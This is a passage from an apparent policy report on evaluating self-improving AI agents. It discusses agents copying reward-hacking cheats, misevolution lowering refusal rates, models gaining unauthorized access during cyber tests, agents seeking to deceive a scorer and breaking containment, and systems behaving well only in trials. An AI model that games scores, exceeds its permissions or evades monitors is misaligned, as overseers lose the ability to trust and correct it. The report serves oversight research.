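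Rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents could see their teammates' submissions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing).

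Vaid studied teams, not search loops, but many loops put programs from the archive into the proposer's prompt, which is a similar kind of exposure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, an agent that has disabled a detector stays available as a parent, and a perfect score makes it likely to be chosen. It would be sensible to remove such agents from the archive the search uses and keep them in a separate record for people to study.

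### When a real improvement costs safety

An agent can also become less safe as its performance genuinely improves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this "misevolution" and looks for it in four ways that agents change themselves. Each change was meant to improve performance, and the researchers tested safety separately.

The first route is the model itself. The researchers tested language models trained on tasks the models had made up, such as coding problems. All of them became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers then repeated the training with two models, measuring safety every 10 steps for 200 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. An agent that had taught itself to use a computer lost its habit of avoiding phishing sites.

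Memory can have the same effect without changing the model. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and stored the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and produced working harmful code for 20.6% of all requests, up from 0.6%.

In other tests, the researchers gave seven models hand-written memories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. Several leading models then followed the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the memories, none of them did. Because the researchers wrote the memories, the result shows how models use misleading experience but not how often they acquire it. In one simulation of 100 rounds, however, a customer-service agent acquired such experience on its own. Its behaviour was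 stable until about round 50, after which it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as the way to please customers.

To test tools, the researchers gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. An agent could build a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second, where a careless tool would create a security hole. On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the pairs. The researchers also offered agents popular software projects with hidden malicious code, and even the best model rejected only 7.3% of them. These figures are worrying, but they are weaker evidence of misevolution than the memory results because there is no earlier measurement to compare them with. An agent that wrote new code for every task might be just as careless.

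The last route is the workflow, the sequence of steps that an agent follows. One search spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming problems and produced a harmless-looking one, in which the model makes three attempts and then chooses or combines the best parts. Under this workflow, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step selected for the most detailed answer, which is often the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

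Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each route:

| Route | Measure (higher is safer) | Before | After | With the remedy | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Safe responses from one small model | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% | Extra safety training |
| Memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | A note that memories are only for reference |
| Tools | Rejection of malicious projects by the best model | No comparison | 7.3% | 69.0% | An instruction to check for safety |
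| Workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | A safety instruction in the final step |

The instruction to check outside projects made a large difference, probably because the agents had not been looking for malicious code. None of the other remedies restored the original level of safety.

Misevolution makes old test results out of date, as Sheth and colleagues warned, but it doesn't spoil the tests themselves as luck and objective hacking do, so a company can run them again. Shao and colleagues found all these losses with separate safety tests that no search had tried to pass. A loss as large as the one in the memory experiment would be hard to miss. The timing of the tests matters more, since a monthly test could track a gradual decline but might come three weeks after a sudden collapse like the customer-service agent's.

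### Putting safety into the score

If safety declines because the search ignores it, developers could make the search reward safety. Rosser and Foerster (2025) tried this in *AgentBreeder*, an evolutionary search over scaffolds that scores each candidate on safety as well as capability. When the search favoured safe designs, scores on safety benchmarks rose by 79.4% on average, while capability stayed the same or improved. Rosser and Foerster then reversed the safety goal, and the search found scaffolds that were easy to attack while it continued to optimize their capability.

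Together, the two results suggest that capability and safety needn't conflict in a scaffold, but that a good capability score is very weak evidence about safety. This is a reason to test both inside the loop. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* similarly suggests testing each new agent for safety before it edits the next one.

A safety benchmark that guides a search is no longer held out. If 100 scaffolds are equally safe, the one with the best safety score will look safer than it is because its score is partly luck, just as the best of 100 equal coding agents looks more capable than it is. An agent might also learn to recognize the benchmark's style of harmful request and refuse only those. A pass mark reduces the inflation because the search then doesn't favor higher safety scores among the candidates that pass. But the company would still need a second safety test that the search has never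 used, and should base the release decision on that test.

### Why the gate needs a fresh adversary

In adversarial search, a system that has trained for months against one attacker will be good at resisting that attacker, so evaluators learn almost nothing by running the same attacker again at the release gate. For example, a repairer that had trained only on the one-line bugs from Wei and colleagues' plain prompt could have become excellent at fixing those without learning to fix any others.

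Adversarial search can still be useful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that setting systems against each other made them better at repairing security flaws. But the final test needs an adversary that behaves differently from those used in the search, such as a model from another developer or people who took no part in it.

A single outside tester can easily miss problems. In a contest that Gray Swan held from November 16 to 27, 2026, 4,508 people tried to make AI models break their rules. They made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded, but only 1,179 of the participants, about a quarter, succeeded even once. A company that hired one participant at random would most likely have learned of no problems. If it hired ten, working independently, the chance that at least one would find something is about 95%. This figure covers all the models in the contest,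 so a company with a more resistant system would need more testers.

The number of attempts matters too. Attacks on GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model in the contest, succeeded in only 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A release gate should therefore state how many attempts a system has to withstand, and the number should be larger for a product with a million users than for a trial with fifty volunteers.

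If the company repairs the weaknesses that outside testers found and then invites the same testers back, the second test will partly measure how well the company learned from the first. The company needs either new testers or a reserve of attacks that it has never used to improve the system.

### Tests that reach real systems

All these remedies require more testing, and testing can itself do harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had also turned off their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in tests of what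 a model can do.

The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August, after the company had begun gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

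The internet connection is sometimes deliberate. AISI left it on when it tested Claude Mythos 5, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer runs its cybersecurity tests with internet access.

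An AI system can break containment as part of hacking its objective. According to Faisal, before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They had a reason to look outside the sandbox because they were trying to raise their score.

None of these accounts concerns a search loop like the imagined company's, but such a loop would make the problem larger. Testing 200 candidates on 300 bugs each night takes 60,000 runs, all with agents that nobody has evaluated yet. A sandbox flaw that matters once in 50,000 runs would matter about once a night. The acceptance test therefore needs containment at least as strong as the pre-release evaluation's, although companies will be most tempted to save money on it.

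One option is to have language models simulate the whole computer environment, as AISI did in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), so that no action can affect a real system. AISI still found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But a simulation may not respond as a real system would, and a model that recognizes the simulation may behave differently. A company could use simulation for the thousands of nightly tests and save a realistic, closely guarded copy of a customer's system for the few candidates it might release.

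### What each view gains or loses

The marker episode strengthens the case for search with benchmarks, sandboxes and oversight, because the record of changes worked as its designers hoped. Misevolution weakens that case, since a person could read every line of the improved workflow and find nothing wrong. The 2026 incidents support requiring sandboxes but also show that a sandbox needs testing before anyone relies on it.

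Stricter acceptance tests are the best way to screen out lucky results, but they do almost nothing to prevent objective hacking. A gate like PACE accepts candidates with a large and consistent advantage, so a cheat that works on every task would pass easily. Such a gate can help with safety only if someone includes safety among the things it measures, which Cai and colleagues' limit on damage to existing behaviour would allow.

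Misevolution is the strongest evidence so far for evaluating a system as long as it evolves. It is stronger than the formal argument from novelty because it involves measured losses in agents that were only trying to get better at their work. But if developers adjust the search after every result, the held-out test gradually becomes part of the search. Continual testing therefore requires a budget for new questions and new adversaries as well as a schedule.

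Human approval of each generation has a clear purpose, which is to ask how a surprisingly good score came about. An approver who sees only a perfect score and a tidy edit will probably approve it, so the approver should also see new safety results for the successor and a list of the parts of the system that the detectors depend on.

For frontier developers, an inflated safety score is a more serious error than an inflated score for dangerous capability. A capability score inflated by luck may lead a company to adopt safeguards earlier than necessary, which is a fairly minor mistake, but if search has inflated a safety score, the company may release a system it should have held back. Developers can therefore tolerate some reuse of their capability tests, but they should keep the safety tests that decide a release out of any search, including searches their own staff do by hand.

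## Whether developers' frameworks cover systems built by search

Keeping a safety test out of the search helps only if somebody is required to run it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks mainly for new models, but a search loop can produce a new agent every night without producing a new model. The frameworks clearly cover some systems built by search and leave others to the developer's judgement. They don't bind a company that runs a search on someone else's model.

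### Five points of comparison

The last column of this table combines several proposals from researchers and policy groups, which don't all make the same demands.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Proposals for self-improving systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of evaluation | Deployments of models and agents | Models | Each change, each successor or the whole search process |
| Trigger | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Every accepted change or every successor |
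| Evaluator out of the system's reach | No general requirement | A recommendation for the industry | Yes, in the stricter proposals |
| Internal use | Counts for agents that substantially raise the capability frontier | Counts for models with significantly greater risks | Counts |
| After a later change | New evaluation if capability or conditions change enough | Next Risk Report, or earlier if risks rise significantly | New test or approval before the change takes effect |

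OpenAI's framework covers the widest range of systems because it applies to "any new or updated deployment" that meets the trigger. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover models, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "frontier AI models". Gong and colleagues propose testing a search process as a whole, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits to doing this. A company could therefore properly evaluate the agent a search process produces today and still know little about what the same process will produce next month.

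The triggers are partly circular. OpenAI must evaluate an incremental update that brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but it has to measure the update to find out whether it does. This is manageable with a few updates a year but much harder with one every night. Small gains can also add up without any single update looking significant. If an agent scores 20% on a hacking test and each of thirty updates raises its score by 2% of the previous value, the agent ends up at 36%.

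OpenAI already has a suitable tool in its "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests with preset levels that indicate when a system may have reached a threshold. If staff ran these tests on every new incumbent and compared the results with those of the last fully evaluated version, they would catch the slow rise as well as a sudden one.

When the frameworks address independence, they deal more with the evaluator's ties to the company than with the system's access to the evaluation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess the company's models for alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work on site under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. Google DeepMind's arrangements look weaker. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the latest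 revision but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

An outside assessor can still be misled by a log that the system can edit. Clymer and colleagues therefore want oversight that withstands internal agents' attempts to subvert it, unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy. Anthropic similarly recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers across the industry carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence about risk.

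There is good evidence that developers' frameworks should cover internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks led to failures that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. A rule that applied only from public release would have come too late to address these failures.

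### A searched scaffold around a released model

Suppose OpenAI searches for a better scaffold for a coding agent but doesn't change the language model, which it released months ago. OpenAI's framework covers agentic systems that are "a substantial increase in the capability frontier", so OpenAI has to evaluate the new agent if it meets that description.

Many scaffolds found by search won't meet it. A search might raise an old model from 20% to 50% on a benchmark where the company's newest model already scores 70%. This doesn't advance the frontier, but the old model may have weaker safeguards, chosen when it seemed less capable. OpenAI's general rule still applies if the agent has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that those safeguards don't address. The company must also reassess when "significant new features" make its earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. This wording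 arguably requires a new evaluation, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases.

Anthropic's policy is looser here. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable "model", and it could reasonably argue that a new scaffold is not a model. Its next Risk Report must present evidence about the capabilities of every publicly deployed model, so the better scaffold might come up there, up to six months later. Anthropic's 2024 policy was more specific. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with the efficiency of algorithms) or after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", which would naturally include better scaffolds. The current policy no longer contains this rule.

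Google DeepMind's framework arguably calls for a new evaluation too. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the company's thresholds as capability levels at which "frontier AI models or systems" may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An agent is a system, so if the new scaffold took the agent over a threshold, Google DeepMind would have good reason to review the agent's safety case before launch. In April 2026 the company added lower levels, meant to help it spot less extreme risks sooner. These should also make it easier to notice when a scaffold has brought a model close to a threshold.

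If the imagined company runs the same search on a model it rents from one of these developers, no framework requires the company to evaluate the result. The developer might never see the scaffold, so its best opportunity to account for such a scaffold is in its own evaluation of the model, before anyone outside has built one.

### When the test scaffold is too weak

Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, and search makes it harder to be sure that an evaluation has done so. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search more than doubled a frozen model's score on SWE-bench. If search improves a dangerous ability similarly, a developer that tests with an ordinary scaffold could conclude that a model is well below a threshold that it will soon cross when customers build better scaffolds.

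OpenAI has the most explicit answer. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the "best presently-available scaffolds" and the most capable system settings. If it plans to release a model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, since attackers could do the same. Even then, it regards a single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". It watches for better techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but sets no date.

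The other answer is to leave a safety margin. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, as it did with Astra in August 2026. This is a sensible rule for systems built by search because the company has to show that a model is safe. But it still has to know how large a margin to leave.

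Suppose that a score of $T$ on a hacking test indicates a dangerous model, and that a searched scaffold multiplies a model's score by $k$. A developer that measures a score of $s$ with an ordinary scaffold can rule out danger only if

$$s < \frac{T}{k}$$

$k$ was about 1.4 for o3-mini and 3.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench scaffold. If $T$ is 60%, a developer using 1.4 would clear any model that scores below 42%, while one using 3.1 would clear only models below 19%. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold made almost no difference to two Claude models' scores. No single multiplier would suit all of these cases. The figures also come from ordinary programming, so they may be a poor guide to hacking. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its testing method in 2024 because of a similar difficulty.

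It would be better for the developer to run its own search than to use an existing scaffold. Which scaffold is the "best presently-available" depends on how hard somebody has looked for one, so a developer that uses an existing one hasn't tested against an attacker who is willing to search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main run cost about $22,000, which a criminal group could afford and which is a very small expense for a frontier developer. Luck would somewhat inflate the winning score, but overestimating a dangerous capability is more cautious than underestimating it.

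This approach has two limits. First, a search needs a score that a computer can produce hundreds of times. Hacking exercises provide one, but laboratory studies of biological weapons work do not. For biological weapons, a developer would have to run the search on written questions and then try the best scaffold in a few expert tests. Second, the search would produce an agent optimized for attacks, which the developer would have to guard as carefully as the model's weights.

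### A model trained on data chosen by search

Suppose a search selects the practice bugs or simulated worlds on which a developer trains a model. OpenAI would clearly have to evaluate a new model trained this way for public release, because its framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally, however it chose the training data. Anthropic would have to cover such a model in its next Risk Report, with a separate analysis sooner if the model was significantly more capable than those already analyzed.

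It is less clear whether the frameworks cover updates to an existing model. OpenAI says that fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is reasonable for most fine-tuning, but the kind of misevolution that Shao and colleagues found could make a model refuse fewer dangerous requests without making it more capable, and a trigger based on capability would miss that change.

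Requirements that OpenAI added in 2026 partly close this gap. In August, OpenAI said it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol models use tools. It had previously concentrated monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest. An update trained on searched environments would therefore face some scrutiny of its behaviour regardless of its benchmark scores.

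The safety documents that OpenAI wants to require before it continues a frontier training run could also state what the search rewarded when it selected the data. If the search favoured environments that raised scores on a particular safety test, for example, reviewers would know not to rely on that test.

Anthropic comes closer to examining the process itself. At its threshold for automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development and have AI systems search the logs for problems, including training data or processes that conflict with its constitution, the public document that describes how its models should behave. This check could find a bad set of searched environments before the finished model showed any signs of a problem. Clymer and colleagues' warning about letting AI systems judge safety evidence would also apply to the systems searching the logs.

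### A research system that changes its own tools every day

The hardest case is a system that never leaves the company, such as a group of agents that a developer uses for AI research and that rewrite their own tools every day. OpenAI clearly has to evaluate such a system when it first goes into use if it substantially raises the capability frontier, since OpenAI's framework includes "significant agents deployed only internally". Anthropic has to include any internal model deployed for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" in a Risk Report. Google DeepMind reviews the safety case for large-scale internal deployments of models that have reached its advanced thresholds for AI research. Flynn and colleagues explain that such models could act in unintended ways and are likely to become part of AI development.

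None of this wording clearly requires a new evaluation after each day's changes. OpenAI would need one if a change brought an unexpectedly significant gain. OpenAI's rules also require the system to pass a review before it moves to internal deployment. Adding a new tool doesn't move the system to another stage, so it doesn't automatically reopen that review.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. Otherwise, it need not cover the system until the next Risk Report. By then, the published evidence could be about seven months old, and the system could have gone through more than 200 further versions. Anthropic also promises to keep its safeguards in line with what a report describes, or to track and report noteworthy deviations. If the agents switched off a monitor, the next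 report should mention it, but a new tool that left every safeguard in place might go unreported.

The safeguards that follow an evaluation can also be a poor fit. If a model reaches OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement, the corresponding row of the framework requires only strong security controls. The requirement for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment is in the row for cybersecurity. A research system that speeds up AI development but isn't very good at hacking could thus be well protected against theft without meeting that other standard. (OpenAI does list a separate report on misalignment as a potential response when highly capable models can also act alone for long periods.)

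Continuous monitoring suits this case better than occasional evaluation because it covers whichever version is running. But OpenAI's August requirement for training and evaluation runs depends on the model's capability, so a weaker model in a very good scaffold could fall outside it, even if the whole agent is as capable as one the requirement covers.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments could arrange continuous evaluations of internally deployed models, similar to the tests that government institutes already run before some public releases. They also suggest interviewing or surveying technical staff. Interviews would be an easy way to learn how often a system changes and whether anyone still reads the changes, neither of which benchmarks measure.

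### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a report. A new scaffold probably doesn't require one, because it doesn't change the model, but further training on data found by search might.

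The Act also covers models that developers use internally. Large developers must describe how they manage the risk that such a model will evade oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These rules would apply to the self-changing research system if its underlying model was large enough. But a quarterly summary might cover 90 versions, and the developer wouldn't need the state's approval for any of them.

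OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework focuses on specific legal obligations, and its scope is correspondingly narrow. It covers models in external use and, "in some cases", internal models that might circumvent oversight.

However, the same document is clearer than the Preparedness Framework about later changes. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will carry out a risk assessment and update its report as appropriate if something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting a model's risks. Its examples include further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, and new uses or "integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increase risk. A scaffold found by search could be such an integration even though the model's weights are unchanged. OpenAI's commitment follows the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use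 to show they comply with the AI Act.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts under the Code as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model. Between these decisions, it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risks have changed. Those evaluations would suit a search loop, but OpenAI says only that it may run them "from time to time".

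A company that modifies another developer's model faces a different test. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it generally becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where each $C$ is the computing power used for training. If the original model took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the company could use up to $10^{25}$ more before it crossed the line. A search over scaffolds trains nothing, so the left side is zero however many candidates the loop tries. The imagined company could triple a model's hacking score without becoming its provider. The Commission's test is easy to apply, but for scaffolds it measures the wrong thing.

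In early December 2026, the US Congress was considering three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. That requirement would not by itself affect a research system that stays inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could much more easily see a system change from day to day, but most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

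### Does search need a rule of its own?

Capability thresholds apply however a system was built, which is a good argument against a special rule for systems built by search. Such a rule would also have to define search, and companies would soon argue over whether the definition covers an engineer who tries fifty prompts in an afternoon.

The argument holds for a new public model trained on searched data, since the developer has to evaluate the model anyway. It also holds for a searched scaffold if the developer applies its thresholds to the whole agent. OpenAI's wording allows this, and Anthropic could achieve it by adding the word "system" to the trigger for its separate analyses.

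The argument fails for the research system that changes every day. The thresholds still apply in principle, but nobody has to measure the system often enough to know when it has crossed one. A large team of engineers who rewrote the tools daily would create the same difficulty, so search isn't really the cause. The frameworks lack a rule about accumulated change. METR lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements of developers' policies, so such a rule would fit into existing documents.

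A developer could require a new full evaluation as soon as any one of these conditions holds:

$$c_t - c_0 > m_c \qquad h_t - h_0 > m_h \qquad t - t_0 > L$$

Here $c$ is the score on an automated test of dangerous capability, $h$ is the rate of harmful behaviour on a separate test, and $t$ is the date. The subscript 0 marks the last full evaluation. The developer sets the allowed changes $m_c$ and $m_h$ and the time limit $L$ in advance. Suppose it allows a rise of ten percentage points in capability, a rise of one point in harmful behaviour, and 30 days. If after twelve days the capability score has risen from 20% to 24% and the rate of harmful behaviour from 1% to 2.5%, the system needs a new evaluation because harmful behaviour has risen by 1.5 points. Under a rule based only on capability, the system could have continued without one. The test of harmful behaviour would need about 1,000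 runs each time to distinguish a rise of that size from chance.

A further requirement, specific to search, would be a list of the tests that guided the loop. Evaluators need it so that they can discount good results on those tests. OpenAI already considers how robust its evaluation methods are when it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, so the list would belong in the Capabilities Report. The developer could produce it with almost no effort, since the loop can't run without those tests.

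## What a staged release can show about a system that keeps changing

A company that re-evaluates its agent on schedule still has to decide how far to trust it between evaluations. In a staged deployment, the company infers from the agent's having done no harm with fifty volunteers that it can risk giving the agent to a tenth of its customers. The strength of that inference depends on how many times the volunteers used the agent, and it weakens if the customers get a different agent from the one the volunteers tried.

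### What each stage adds

For the imagined company's coding agent, the stages look roughly like this:

| Stage | What the company can learn there for the first time | Who or what bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Whether the agent can do the work, and how it reacts when testers provoke it | Nobody, as long as the containment holds |
| Internal use | How it handles long, untidy tasks with real permissions | The company's code, data and future systems |
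| Limited outside access | How it copes with unfamiliar projects and inexperienced users | A few customers, who can agree to the risk beforehand |
| General release | How often very rare failures happen, and what determined attackers try | All customers, and people who never agreed to anything |

The company's own programmers know the agent's weak points and avoid them without thinking. Volunteers can expose more failures because they don't know those weak points and they bring projects in languages that nobody at the company uses. But a trial with fifty volunteers gives criminals little to steal, so a trial without incidents is poor evidence about attacks, which become worthwhile once the agent can reach thousands of customers' systems.

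A company learns more if it changes one thing at a time. If it gives the agent new users and internet access on the same day, and password leaks then increase, it won't know which change to undo.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that every use of the agent has the same chance $p$ of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

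$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly $-3$. After 3,000 clean uses, the company can claim a harm rate below 1 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 clean uses. If one of the 3,000 uses is harmful, the 3 rises to about 4.7, and the company can claim only a rate below about 1 in 630.

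The fifty volunteers, together using the agent 600 times a day, would reach 3,000 uses in five days but would need 500 days to reach 300,000. A tenth of all customers, at 30,000 uses a day, would reach 300,000 in ten days. However, an agent whose true harm rate was exactly at the limit would do harm about three times during the test, whatever the limit is. A company that can't accept three leaked passwords therefore has to collect this evidence in a sandbox.

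It is also optimistic to assume that the uses are independent. A fault may depend entirely on how a customer has set up a project, so that it appears every time or never. The volunteers' 3,000 uses would then count as 50 observations, and the company could conclude only that the fault affects fewer than about 6% of setups.

### When the count starts again

Suppose the search loop replaces the agent after every 3,000 uses. By the end of the hundredth version's run, the company has 300,000 clean uses, but no version has more than 3,000 of its own. The bound for each is still 1 in 1,000, and the next version starts with no record. If the company promotes a new version every night, each gets 600 uses and the bound is 1 in 200.

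The combined record shows that the average harm rate of the 100 versions is at most 1 in 100,000. But the average would still be within that limit if 99 versions were harmless and one did harm once in 1,000 uses, and the company wouldn't know whether its customers now have that version.

The record also provides some evidence about the loop itself. A version that did harm in one use out of 100 would almost certainly have been caught within 3,000 uses. If none of 100 versions was that bad, the same formula, applied to versions instead of uses, puts the share of such versions among those the loop produces below about 3%. This estimate applies to the next version only if the loop keeps producing versions of the same kind. The company has little reason to expect that when the loop's proposer rewrites itself, which is a practical example of Sheth and colleagues' point that safety certificates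 expire.

### Carrying evidence to the next version

If the company freezes a snapshot of the agent and sends it through all the stages, every clean use counts towards the same bound. But customers then use an older agent than the company has, and each new snapshot has to start over unless the company can argue that some of the old evidence still applies.

One way to make that argument is to run the old and new versions side by side on recorded tasks. If $m$ tasks turn up no case where the new version does harm and the old one did not, the new version's harm rate is at most about $3/m$ higher. To keep that bound near 1 in 100,000, the company still needs about 300,000 comparisons, but it can run them in a sandbox without exposing any customers.

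A small change can reduce the number of runs as well. Let $q$ be the share of uses that reach the changed part of the agent, and $h$ the new version's harm rate in those uses. If everything else works as before, then

$$p_{\text{new}} \leq p_{\text{old}} + q\,h$$

Suppose an edit affects only how the agent reads spreadsheets, which it does in 2% of its uses. To keep the added harm below 1 in 100,000, the company has to show that $h$ is below 1 in 2,000, which takes 6,000 clean spreadsheet tasks instead of 300,000 tasks of every kind. This works for ordinary code with clear boundaries, but not for an edit to the agent's main prompt, because the language model reads that prompt in every use and $q$ is 100%.

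Rollback is valuable because the old version's track record still applies, so the company can always return to a better-tested system. It adds no evidence about the new version. The sooner the company notices a problem, the more harm rollback prevents. At 30,000 uses a day and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a company that takes two days to notice will roll back after about 60 harmful uses.

### Change plans for medical devices

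American regulators already allow some learning systems to change without a new review each time. Under a December 2022 law, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test and install each one, and what could go wrong. If a later change follows the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need to apply again. In December 2024 guidance, the FDA recommended that plans contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use.

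For example, a program might look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan could allow retraining on images from a new camera, as long as the new version does at least as well as the old one on reserved photographs that doctors have labelled. If it does worse, hospitals keep the old version. The manufacturer has to apply again if it wants the program to detect glaucoma too.

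The imagined company could write a similar plan for its coding agent. The plan might allow the loop to improve how the agent searches a codebase but not to change the agent's permissions, its monitors or the tests. An edit outside those limits would go back to the first stage. The plan would work well for routine edits. The company would also have to say in advance which results would make it reject a change.

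The comparison fails for the edits that make search worth running, because a device manufacturer knows what it wants to change, while a search finds changes nobody had thought of. A plan that permitted any edit that raised the score would satisfy the company's engineers, but a regulator would learn nothing from it. The eye program also produces one answer that a doctor can check and doesn't help build its successor, whereas a coding agent can take thousands of actions, some after a stranger has tried to trick it. No agency with the FDA's powers reviews plans for coding agents, so the company would be approving its own.

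### Failures that the arithmetic misses

Some failures are too rare to show up in a staged release. A company needs three million uses without harm to support a claim that the harm rate is below 1 in a million. If a million customers each use the agent ten times a day, a failure at that rate still happens about ten times a day.

Other failures happen late. The agent might write a program today with a security hole that an attacker finds next year, and a five-day trial would count this as a clean use. If only a share $d$ of harmful uses comes to light before the stage ends, the bound becomes

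$$p \leq \frac{3}{d\,n}$$

If staff detect only 10% of faults ($d$ = 10%), 3,000 uses with no detected fault support only a fault rate below 1 in 100. The company also has to estimate $d$, for instance by planting known faults and counting how many its staff find. If the system changes every night, it may be hundreds of versions past the one responsible for a fault by the time anyone discovers it.

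Strategic failures are the hardest, because they break the assumption that the harm rate stays the same from one stage to the next. A system that can distinguish a trial from a full release might behave well only in the trial, in which case no number of clean trial uses would show that the full release is safe. A search that penalizes bad behaviour only in the sandbox can favour agents that behave well only there, even if they have no plan to deceive. The company can look for this by varying the signs that reveal a test and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. A change would be strong evidence of a problem, but no change might only mean that the testers varied the wrong signs.

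### How fast AI systems are changing

Staged release takes time, and the systems are improving quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in stages. At the current pace, the best models at the end of a nine-month rollout would manage tasks almost six times as long as the best models could at the start. Over twelve weeks, the increase would be about 70%.

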